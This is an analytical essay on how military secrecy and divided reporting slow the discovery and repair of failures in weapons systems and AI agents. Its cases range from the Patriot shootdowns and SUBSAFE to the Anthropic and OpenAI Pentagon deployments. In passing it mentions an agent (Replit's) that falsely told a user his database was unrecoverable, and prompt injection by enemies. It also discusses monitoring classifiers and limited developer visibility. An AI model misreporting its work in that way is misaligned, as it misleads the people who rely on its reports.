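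Critics answered that the law does not allow the removal. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cited one statute requiring the test director's annual report to be unclassified and free of dissemination controls, and another requiring the department to post such reports on a public website. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding weapons malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised Warren that the reports would inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that other critics saw the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce oversight.

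The removal was also incomplete. As of August 17 the department had taken down the links, but anyone who knew the addresses could still open the files on its website, and POGO had saved copies. Foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to save their own. The restriction can therefore protect little in the old reports, though it could keep an opponent from adding newer results to a profile. The department has not publicly described a case in which an adversary built such a profile. It might have classified evidence of one, but then the public could not judge the main reason for the decision.

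Withholding a report on a weakness does not fix the weakness, and someone else may find it. The Department of Defense accepts this in computer security, where it runs a program that invites outside researchers to look for flaws in its systems. DoD Cyber Crime Center's *VDP BugBytes* (2026) counts 58,981 vulnerabilities and 5,607 researchers since the program began. In one example, researchers found leftover database files that may have held personal information in readable form, and an opponent could have found them too. However, the researchers report to the department, so the program is stronger evidence for letting outsiders look for flaws than for publishing every flaw immediately.

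Closed reporting also relies on insiders to insist on repairs, and the department has reduced their number. GAO found that the test office's staff had fallen from 126 to 30, a larger cut than the roughly half reported earlier, and that the office had stopped overseeing 90 programs. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cited GAO's finding that the reorganization had reduced the test office's capacity to oversee tests. Congress created the test office in 1983, after inadequately tested weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. If the smaller office misses a fault in an agent, outsiders without a card are now less likely to notice it.

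### Secrecy inside the institution

Candor does require some secrecy within the armed forces. A mechanic who skipped a step has more to fear from a squadron commander than from a newspaper, and the Justice Department's brief said that the Air Force withheld confidential statements from people both inside and outside the government. It circulated safety reports only to those with a need to know. But only the mechanic's name has to stay hidden for this purpose, so other squadrons can still learn which step the mechanic skipped.

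A lesson kept inside one organization may not reach others who need it, as civil aviation learned in 1974. That October, a United Airlines crew had an incident that the airline shared only within the company. In December, TWA Flight 514 hit high ground on its approach to Washington, and 92 people died. NASA's briefing describes the United incident as having foreshadowed the crash, which led to the creation of NASA's reporting system. United's closed channel may have helped its own pilots, but it didn't reach TWA's. Two military programs in separate compartments can run the same model and be just as cut off from each other.

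## The case that secrecy is not the main obstacle

People can also fail to act on a lesson they already know. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defense battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they did not make it a priority because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long.

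In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses this failure to introduce a theory that many military software accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide how to buy and build a system. If he is right, declassifying failure reports would do little good on its own, because the people who read them could not easily change the design.

### Accidents that begin in a contract

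Ding thinks Sagan and the researchers he compared start too late, because they look mainly at what happens after the armed forces receive a system. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that matter for safety come while engineers are still developing the concept.

Military software usually follows a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its operators get to comment only near the end. Ding expects this to cause three problems. Operators receive confusing displays and controls, such as an early Patriot panel so sensitive that, according to an Army psychologist, an insect could change the settings by landing on it. Developers overlook hazards that depend on how crews actually use the system, as in Dhahran. And by the time crews point out a hazard, a redesign is too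 expensive.

Ding tested the theory on four American cases. In each, he traced the decisions that led to the outcome and asked which explanation fit them best. He would count a known fault as strong evidence for his own explanation if it came from the development process and better training could not have overcome it. He chose three accidents that other scholars had explained by complexity or poor training, which makes the test harder. But all three combined waterfall development with a bad outcome, so they cannot show how often software developed that way works safely. Ding also relied on declassified documents, published investigations and people willing to talk, so his study could not have included an accident that was kept completely secret.

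### The Vincennes, the McCain and the Kabul airlift

On July 3, 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for a fighter and reported that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed it climbing. The display did not indicate changes in altitude, so sailors had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during the fight.

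Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with similar systems in Vietnam, had pushed for such an indicator in the 1970s. His managers objected that the screen had little room and that operators might get too much information. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy discussed the software requirements with RCA in one meeting of a few hours. Another researcher has suggested that Aegis reassigned the airliner's track number to a US aircraft that was landing elsewhere and did not alert the crew, which would also have been a design fault.

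Secrecy explains little of this. Jaffe lost his argument inside the company, and the Navy could have sent experienced operators to the meeting. Concern about blame probably mattered more. The 153-page official investigation report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Ding writes that boards of inquiry tend to avoid the design process because their members, usually military operators, do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Outsiders were less reluctant. Within three weeks of the shootdown, federal auditors published a report criticizing the Aegis tests, and a psychologist later told Congress that designers had to consider operators much earlier. Public scrutiny improved the diagnosis even though secrecy had not caused the fault.

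The USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore on August 21, 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew members at different stations take over the steering. They became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely. The crew's exhaustion and poor training also contributed to the collision.

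Sailors already distrusted the screens, and told Navy investigators they regularly disabled them to avoid turning the rudder by accident. The Navy had its own experts on designing controls for people but had not consulted them for the modernization program. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy had not asked them earlier, though no security rule prevented it. It dismissed the ship's top officers but held nobody to account for the software. In 2019, two years after the collision, it announced it would add physical throttles.

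The fourth case went well. In August 2021, US forces and their partners flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days. The surge in flights overloaded the Air Force's planning tool, which had been written by the service's own software unit, Kessel Run. Kessel Run's engineers made several repairs within 12 hours, testing changes on a separate copy while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Nobody had to publish the failure, because the programmers and the planners belonged to the same service. An outside vendor that could not see the network would probably have been slower, so secrecy may do more harm when a company owns the code. Ding also cautions that the evidence comes from a single mission.

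### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are the most useful of Ding's cases, because an Army insider had predicted them and later studied how the Army responded. On March 23, at the start of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery shot down the aircraft, killing both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, believing it was the enemy's. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

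*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how the Patriot system shot down the F/A-18. John Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires. The interceptor flew toward the false track, searched for a target and found the F/A-18. The Army had changed its procedure within days of the first shootdown, and the second happened under the new procedure.

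The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, found three main shortfalls. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by an electronic signal had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Patriot batteries were poorly connected to other radars and command posts. The Patriot also ran largely on automatic, with crews trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

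In Iraq, the areas the Patriots defended faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every alarm would then have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles nearly a third of the time.

According to Hawley, the automatic mode that the Patriot crews trusted came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where far less could cause the computer to make mistakes. After the Gulf War, the Army grew confident in that mode, used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper that operators who only monitor a machine are slow to notice its mistakes and to take back control, but system developers and trainers ignored him. Twelve years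 later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed the records of the Army program meant to fit equipment to the people who use it. Besides Hawley's warning, the Army had results from several operational tests showing that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft. That information did not reach operator training or the crews' standard procedures, and developers never fully fixed the fault. Officials tended to dismiss problems with human performance as training issues to solve later, and most went unsolved.

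Secrecy may have added to the delay. The Army's inquiry reports and the science board's full report are classified, so outsiders could not use them to press for repairs. But Hawley's team could read the inquiry reports and publish an unclassified account of the problem, and the board released a summary. Ding emphasizes the contract, under which Raytheon had been modernizing the Patriot's software since 1985 through a process that left most evaluation until the work was nearly complete. Blame also contributed to the delay. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had given the "ready" order because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

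Knowing the causes did not end the problem. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft under conditions like those in Iraq. Hawley found that the request to release that software to units nevertheless reported that all was well. By 2017 the Army had added checks before firing and taught crews to question the system, but similar incidents still occurred in tests.

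The same reluctance to report bad news appeared in a project that had no accident. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) describes the Army's attempt to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the idea. Units on combat deployments had begun leaving their Shadows behind because other aircraft worked better. Yet the Army continued the program until 2025, and published papers praising it even after announcing its end. Steckler blames a culture that promotes people who report success and gives junior leaders few ways to raise concerns.

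### Errors that nobody discovers

The Army knew about the shootdowns of 2003 because two aircraft were missing. In many other cases it lacks ground truth, a reliable record of the right answer against which to check a system's output. For example, the Patriot's record against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 is in dispute. The Army believed that the system had performed well, but the physicist Theodore Postol told Congress in 1992 that optical evidence pointed to high miss rates. So the confidence that Hawley blames for the later shootdowns rested partly on results that nobody had firmly established. By contrast, the Defense Science Board could call eight of the nine missile engagements in 2003 successful because enough other sensors had observed them.

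When an AI agent gives advice, it will often be harder to find out whether the agent was right. Suppose an agent ranks fifty buildings by how likely they are to hold rockets, and the only one that does comes last. Nobody searches or strikes it. A month later, rockets from that building hit an American base, but the soldiers who investigate the attack don't know that an agent had assessed the building. They therefore write no report, classified or otherwise, on the agent's serious error. A strike on the wrong building leaves more evidence, but it reveals the error only if someone inspects the ruins and can tell what was inside.

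The number of targets makes such checks harder. According to Steckler, a defense intelligence official said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Analysts would need to investigate hundreds of sites a day to confirm every strike, and they would also need to check at least some of the targets the system had rejected.

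Missing data can also prevent anyone from checking a failure later. A Navy official said the service kept "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produced, and an Army project manager described the Army's data as scattered and unlabeled. Declassification cannot make the images an agent received available if nobody stored them.

Unlike war, realistic peacetime tests can provide correct answers to check decisions against. In the Aegis tests before the Vincennes shootdown, crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat from the way the Navy ran the exercise, so a high score would be weak evidence of how they would perform in combat.

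Civilian organizations lack ground truth too. A company whose hiring agent rejects a good applicant may never learn what that person would have achieved. But secrecy can make the military's problem worse. People who lived near a destroyed building often know what it contained, and reporters or aid groups can ask them. To use their answers to correct the agent, someone has to match them to the strike and to the agent's recommendation, and the armed forces may keep both secret. The lack of ground truth is therefore an obstacle separate from secrecy only where no outsider knows the answer either.

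### Which civilian lessons carry over

Another argument that secrecy matters little is that many military tools run the same commercial models that companies use. If a failure originates in the model, it should also appear in civilian work, where far more people can run into it. The armed forces could then learn from the public record without releasing anything of their own. They would still have to check that their model behaves the same way, since a classified network may run an older or modified version.

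Suppose a military maintenance agent fails to find an aircraft's repair history and wrongly tells the mechanic that nobody can recover it. The Replit agent similarly told Jason Lemkin that his database could not be recovered. If both agents state unchecked guesses as facts because of how developers trained their models, mechanics can already learn from the civilian case to try the backup before believing the agent.

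Classified data can cause errors that civilian users will not see. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management Aids* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty or outdated training data among the hazards of AI in air and missile defense. The records an agent looks up while working can also mislead it. For example, a secret database might leave a field blank both for radar sites that have closed and for sites that clouds hid from a satellite. An agent that reads every blank as "closed" would report a working radar as abandoned. Civilian developers may know that agents misread blanks, but only someone with access to this database could discover that its blanks have two meanings.

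Some errors depend on how a military tool works. The Patriot's "ready" order could mislead an agent as it misled the officer in 2003. Told to prepare a battery, the agent might move the launchers to ready without checking whether the battery was in automatic mode, in which case the battery would fire. A civilian developer might see no mistake in the model's behavior, because the danger lies in what the command does in that mode. A trucking company has no equivalent tool, so its experience would provide no warning.

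Failures on rare tasks would be hard to learn from even without secrecy. An agent that schedules military flights might work well for two years and then have to plan an evacuation like the one from Kabul. The extra flights overload the planning tool, which returns only half the schedule. The agent mistakes that half for the full schedule and assigns two aircraft to the same landing slot. An airline could have a similar problem after a snowstorm, but it would seldom face such a sudden increase in flights at a single airport with a fixed deadline. Until the next evacuation, even the Air Force might have no second case to compare with the first.

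Enemies also deceive military systems in ways that few civilians would try. Steckler recounts that US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood decoys, and China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an opponent's data. An agent that counts vehicles in drone images could mistake inflatable decoys for tanks. But some kinds of deception threaten both military and civilian systems. Civilian developers already work on defenses against prompt injection, and an enemy's hidden instructions would exploit the same weakness as a criminal's.

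The civilian record can help with failures that originate in the model, but much less with those that depend on the setting. Nobody has published figures on how military failures divide between the two.

Even a well-known public lesson may go unused. In the Army's Patriot records, Hawley found no mention of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the Vincennes shootdown, or the failure of a $3.5 billion air traffic control project in the 1990s. Specialists had widely discussed all three, which raised similar questions about people who supervise automated systems. Secrecy cannot explain why the Army's experts did not apply those lessons. With an AI agent, though, the armed forces must work out whether a failure came from the model, the data or the tool before they know which civilian cases are relevant. If the model is commercial, they may need the developer's help.

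## Whether reports are combined and reach the model's developer

People who agree that the public will never see most military failure reports may still disagree about what happens to those reports inside the armed forces. If one office collects them all, secrecy from the public may delay a correction very little, but if each program keeps its own, a fault can recur many times before anyone has enough cases to recognize it. Even a complete collection has limited value if the fault lies in a commercial model and the company that built it never hears about the failures.

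### Three reports in one pool

A model with invented numbers illustrates how much keeping reports in separate pools could matter. Suppose a fault in an agent causes 12 similar failures a year across the armed forces, at random times. Someone reports each failure, and an analyst notices the pattern as soon as any one pool contains three of these reports.

If there is only one pool, it receives a report a month on average, so the third arrives after an average of 3 months.

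Suppose that each report is equally likely to come from any of six programs and that nobody can see more than one program's pool. A pool can reach three reports as early as the third report overall and must do so by the thirteenth, because six pools can hold at most 12 reports with no more than two in each. After five reports, there is a 79 percent chance that no pool has reached three. That chance falls to 46 percent after seven reports and 7 percent after ten. Adding up these chances for every number of reports from zero to 12 gives the average number needed, 7.30. At one report a month, the first program to notice the pattern does so after about 7.3 months on average.

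The other five programs still know nothing about the fault. Each program receives a report only every six months, so it waits 18 months on average for its third. The last of the six waits almost 33 months for its third report, and by then the fault has caused about 33 failures.

A pool that everyone can read, like the civilian record, is undivided, but many failures never enter it. If it captures a share p of failures, the third report arrives after 3/p months on average.

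| Arrangement | Average time until someone notices |
|---|---|
| One common pool, every failure reported | 3 months |
| Open pool that captures half of the failures | 6 months |
| Six sealed pools, first program to notice | 7.3 months |
| Open pool that captures a quarter of the failures | 12 months |
| Six sealed pools, a given program | 18 months |
| Six sealed pools, last program to notice | 33 months |

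The open pool is slower than the six sealed ones if it captures less than about 41 percent of the failures (3 divided by 7.3). This supports the defenders of closed reporting, since the civilian record may well miss more than half of all agent failures. However, the comparison assumes that the first program to notice can warn the others. If it can't, the relevant comparison is with each program's own 18 months, and the open pool is faster if it captures more than a sixth of the failures.

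### Where the model could mislead

The model favors the sealed system by assuming that it captures every failure. If the six programs record only half of their failures, the first one notices after 14.6 months, and an open pool that captures 21 percent of failures notices just as soon. Commanders can order people to report, so the military might capture a larger share of failures than civilians do, but nobody has published either figure.

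Programs are also unlikely to have equal shares of the failures. If one program has half of them and the other five have a tenth each, the average time until any program notices the fault falls to about 5.5 months. A large platform such as GenAI.mil could therefore find a common fault fairly quickly by itself, but a small compartmented program with a tenth of the failures would wait 30 months on average for its third report.

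Failures also don't always occur at random times. A bad model update might affect every program in the same week, and the six pools of reports would then fill up at almost the same time. Keeping reports separate delays discovery most when a fault appears only occasionally in each program.

Three reports is an arbitrary threshold. If two are enough, reaching the threshold takes an average of 2 months with a common pool and 3.8 months with six sealed ones. If an engineer can identify the fault from one failure, both arrangements take a month. A complete log can therefore reduce the delay caused by separating reports, if someone with the right expertise reads it.

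The model also assumes that an analyst will recognize that three reports describe the same fault, even when they are worded differently and scattered among 10,000 entries. Newsworthy failures are more likely to enter an open pool, so it might capture almost no reports about package sizes in a parts catalogue. Collecting three reports of that fault could then take many years on average.

### What the weapon designers were not shown

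The history of nuclear weapons is a partial test of whether secret organizations combine their reports. Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the devices meant to prevent an accidental explosion. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes how weapon designers there lacked full records of the accidents their weapons had been in. The designers had clearances and safety was their job, but the armed forces handled the weapons in the field and held the reports.

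An AI company whose model runs on a secret network is in a similar position, because it can redesign the system but may not know how it fails in use. Without reports, Sandia's engineers could still study in a laboratory what fire or a crash did to a weapon, and they used the results to design safer components. An AI company can also test its own model, but it would have to guess which secret databases and tools the model works with.

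The Sandia case cannot show how many months or years the missing records delayed the recognition of dangers. Some dangers might have been just as hard to recognize with a complete file.

Shared databases do not solve the problem by themselves. In 1995, before the services had the common lessons database JLLIS, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that units were repeating mistakes from earlier exercises and operations, although every service had a program for collecting lessons. Some of the programs did not analyze their entries for trends. In 2018 GAO found that the services' safety centers were not collecting aviation mishap data in a standard form. Both audits are older than military AI agents, and neither measured how well people use JLLIS today. But declassifying the entries would not have removed most of the obstacles they found.

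An AI model with access to every program's reports could match three descriptions of one fault even if each used different words, but it could also reveal one program's secrets to another. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI infrastructure company, told Fortune (2026) that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. In his example, an Iraq analyst should not be reading covert reports on Chinese military technology. The model might need to give its results only to a few people with access to everything, who would still have to decide what to tell the programs.

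### What Anthropic could see

Even after someone finds a pattern of failures, correcting it may require sharing it outside the government. The fullest public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024.

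The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show that the developer, Anthropic, gets very little information about the deployment. It supplies the model to the department or to a main contractor, and its role in the deployment ends there. It cannot view the department's prompts. The version made for national security customers, Claude Gov, has a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The commercial version, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes stop it.

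The department had granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says that its staff had clearances too. Even with these clearances, the company could influence how its model behaved in the department's operations only before the model went into use.

The government feared that Anthropic might alter Claude, so Anthropic had an interest in emphasizing how little access it had. But the government offered no evidence that Anthropic had more access than it claimed.

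Anthropic also states in the court record that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, it "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Claude may have performed very well, but the department used it for intelligence and targeting work on a large scale, and it would be surprising if a language model made no mistakes worth reporting in that time. The statement is at least consistent with a system that passes praise to the developer but not reports of failures. It does not show, however, what the contractors between the department and Anthropic heard.

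One failure at a civilian agency did reach Anthropic. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned of this and worked with the agency and other companies to fix it. The failure was easy to notice and report because a refusal is obvious to the user and the network was not a classified military one. A wrong answer that looked right would have been harder to notice and report.

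The dispute may also have made developers more careful about asking how their models performed in combat, since they now have a reason to worry about how officials will interpret the question. An Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, later cited this inquiry in the memo that justified labeling the company a supply chain risk. The court record does not establish whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the work, the law, or something else, and Anthropic told the department that it did not object to the use.

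Sabotage is a reasonable worry if engineers have control over a model, but they do not need control to learn from its failures. They could read copies of selected logs in a secure facility without being able to change anything on the network. Officials would still have to trust them with the contents.

An Accenture contractor allegedly connected a coding agent to a Pentagon network. Anthropic could probably see more of this agent's activity than of the authorized copies of Claude, because at least some of it would have passed through the company's own servers. There is no public sign that Anthropic noticed the agent. The Vanguard USA reports that when WIRED asked about the case, Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which tells users not to bypass security controls without authorization.

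### Cleared engineers and safety filters

OpenAI describes a closer relationship in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says that its models will run only in the cloud, with safety controls that OpenAI itself operates. It can run and update classifiers, programs that check the model's use for particular kinds of content. Engineers with clearances will work alongside the government's staff, and safety researchers with clearances will be "in the loop".

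An engineer in that position could read a log that Anthropic would never have received, and might recognize the cause within minutes. But OpenAI designed the arrangement mainly to enforce three limits, on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A classifier for domestic surveillance would not flag an agent that orders 40 boxes of oil filters. The announcement does not say that ordinary errors go to OpenAI, or that a cleared researcher may describe them to colleagues without clearances. The contract passages that OpenAI quoted concern permitted uses, and only the company's own summary mentions the role of its staff.

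OpenAI's later statements are more modest. In its principles for national security work, the company accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government officials to be able to oversee risky uses, with audit logs and similar tools where the danger justifies them. It also intends to share what it learns within the company, as far as legal and security obligations allow.

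A program OpenAI announced in August goes further toward keeping the evidence in government. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promises $5 million in training, technical help and credits to the bodies that oversee national security agencies. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and tool use behind a decision made with AI. An engineer needs much the same records to reconstruct a failure. But the oversight bodies, not OpenAI, will control the evidence and the findings, and only authorized officials may see them. This protects the reviewers' independence from the company whose product they are judging, but a reviewer who finds the cause of an error may have no established way to tell the people who can retrain the model.

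The public evidence about Google mostly concerns who controls the model. The Next Web reports that the company's agreement gives the Pentagon a direct connection to Google's software on air-gapped networks, which have no outside link, and does not involve custom models. The government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If the Pentagon asked Google to loosen a filter, Google would learn that the filter had obstructed someone's work, but it wouldn't necessarily receive the log. The Pentagon would have no reason to make such a request about an agent that had confidently given a wrong answer.

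The other suppliers may have different terms. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, notes that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary from one workspace to another. About 90 percent of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic by early September, and Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Using several models limits the damage from a fault in any one of them, but it can also divide the evidence of a problem among several companies. If the parts catalogue tool misleads three models from three companies, and each company hears about one bad order, each may conclude that its own model made an isolated error, when the fault is in the shared tool.

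The contractors that connect models to military systems could sometimes see the whole pattern of failures. Palantir's Maven platform has switched from Claude to other models, and Michael said that its users had compared ChatGPT and Grok with the model they used before. A contractor in Palantir's position might notice the same mistake before and after the switch, which would suggest that the data or the tools caused it. Whether the contractor is allowed to compare failures across commands depends on its contracts and on the compartments involved.

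### Models trained on secret data

So far, AI models have generally read classified documents only while doing a task. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the department is discussing secure facilities where companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. The government would still own the data, and only company staff with clearances could have access to it. Officials plan to try the method with unclassified data first.

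This could give developers better access to the failures. Staff who train a model on battlefield assessments would have to work where those assessments are kept, and the department could show them failed tasks in the same building. They could also test a correction against real examples, which a developer without access cannot do.

Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* explains that the military versions would be separate from the civilian ones. This separation makes lessons harder to transfer. If a military model learns from ten years of intelligence reports to treat every large truck near a certain border as a missile launcher, the civilian version will not have that habit, so the companies and hobbyists who use it can't discover the error. The error might also be hard to describe to the developer's main training team, because an accurate description could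 reveal what was in the reports.

Compartments would complicate the training further. A model trained on one program's secrets might repeat them to a user in another program. The department could avoid this by training a separate version for each compartment, but then it would have more versions to check, each with fewer users to notice its faults.

### Why a repair may stop at one copy

When a company repairs the version of a model on its own servers, its civilian customers get the repair, but a copy on a classified network stays as it was. According to the California court's order, deployed Claude models cannot change on their own, and Anthropic cannot update them as it would ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the department run security tests and evaluations before they approve the replacement. During those evaluations, Anthropic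 only answers the department's comments and requests.

A company with access to its deployment can change some parts of it more easily than the model. OpenAI says it can update its classifiers, and an administrator can usually edit a system prompt without changing the model. These repairs are quicker, but they affect only the deployments where someone makes them.

Approval for one network does not cover the rest, so a repaired model could reach GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, while the secret network still ran the faulty version. Security testing can also take months. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that the company expected to join the platform early the next month. ChatGPT arrived on August 31 after months of testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).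 That was a new product, and a small repair to an approved one might pass more quickly.

The copies may also differ in ways that affect the repair. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better than the commercial version, which may refuse such material. A correction that makes the commercial model more cautious about doubtful documents could make a military copy reject genuine intelligence reports, so engineers would have to test the correction separately on the military copy.

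Suppose a headquarters uses an agent to schedule aircraft. Some messages give a time without a time zone, and the agent assumes universal time when the sender meant local time. A tanker arrives five hours early. An engineer with a clearance reads the log and solves the headquarters' problem by adding an instruction to the system prompt on that network to ask for the time zone if it is missing.

A special access program that the engineer has never heard of uses a copy of the same model to schedule submarines, and its staff don't know about the tanker. The developer could teach its next model to ask about time zones, which would eventually help the engineer, the program, and every airline and trucking company that uses the civilian version. But the engineer learned the lesson from a classified log and needs permission to share it with the team that trains the model.

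## How fast known failures get corrected

The engineer who found the missing time zone could not yet share the diagnosis. Even if the engineer had permission, the model's other users would have to wait for a new version, and then for evidence that it no longer made the mistake. The delay has three parts: the time from the event to recognizing that it could happen again, from recognition to a fix, and from the fix to confirmation that it works.

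Secrecy can lengthen any of these intervals. But if most of the delay comes after the people responsible for repairs learn of a hazard, sharing the reports more widely may not speed up the repair much. Nobody has published these intervals for military AI agents, so the best evidence comes from older machines.

### The rules that followed the loss of a submarine

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy immediately limited how deep its other submarines could go. In June it created a submarine safety program called SUBSAFE, and on December 20 it issued the program's certification rules. This history comes from *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress by the official in charge of the program's technical requirements.

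Investigators never established exactly why Thresher sank, but they think a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water then shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air pipes the crew needed to empty the ballast tanks. About 3,000 of the submarine's brazed joints had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard. The Navy therefore had a warning before the dive, but it responded quickly only after the deaths.

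The Navy could set up SUBSAFE before it had a complete explanation, because the program covers every part that keeps water out or helps a flooded submarine reach the surface. The Navy certifies the design, materials, fabrication and testing of these parts. It requires written proof of each step, such as a signed weld record or a pressure test result, and keeps the proof for the life of the submarine. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Anyone who opens a certified system for maintenance must document and test the work before the certification applies again.

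Some audits check a particular submarine's records and equipment after construction or a major overhaul. Others check whether an organization, such as a shipyard or a contractor, follows the rules. Before sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the safety office present. Both are independent of the manager, and any of the three can stop the certification over an unresolved problem. A manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot declare the submarine safe alone.

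Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. Scorpion was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, and Admiral Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program would not have addressed. As of April 2026, the Navy had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, according to the military's media service (DVIDS 2026).

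At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 21 submarines since 1963. SUBSAFE probably does not account for the whole difference, because the earlier period includes much more primitive boats, and design and training have improved for other reasons too. The rules also took years to reach the whole fleet. Scorpion was still sailing without certification more than four years after the Navy issued them.

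The absence of submarine losses also hid a decline in the program. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat the requirements as goals.

### The Osprey's clutch and gears

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy use it. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 18 serious non-combat accidents in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. The accident rates were 36 to 88 percent above the Marine Corps and Air Force averages for the previous eight years.

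An unnamed government source disputed that the Osprey is unusually dangerous, telling The Cipher Brief that its rate of 3.28 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours was in line with that of helicopters on similar missions. *Osprey Aircraft*, which Moldafsky (2026) presented to Congress for GAO, gives much higher rates for 2023 and 2024, at 13.93 for the Marine Corps and 88.74 for the Air Force. GAO included Class B accidents, which may explain part of the gap. The Air Force also has only about 50 Ospreys, so a few accidents can change its rate considerably.

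Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which oversees the V-22 Osprey, published its own review on the same day as GAO's report. The review found that seven of the 12 Class A mishaps in the previous four years involved failed parts, and that the program office had already identified the hazards, according to Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025). Two of these hazards have long histories.

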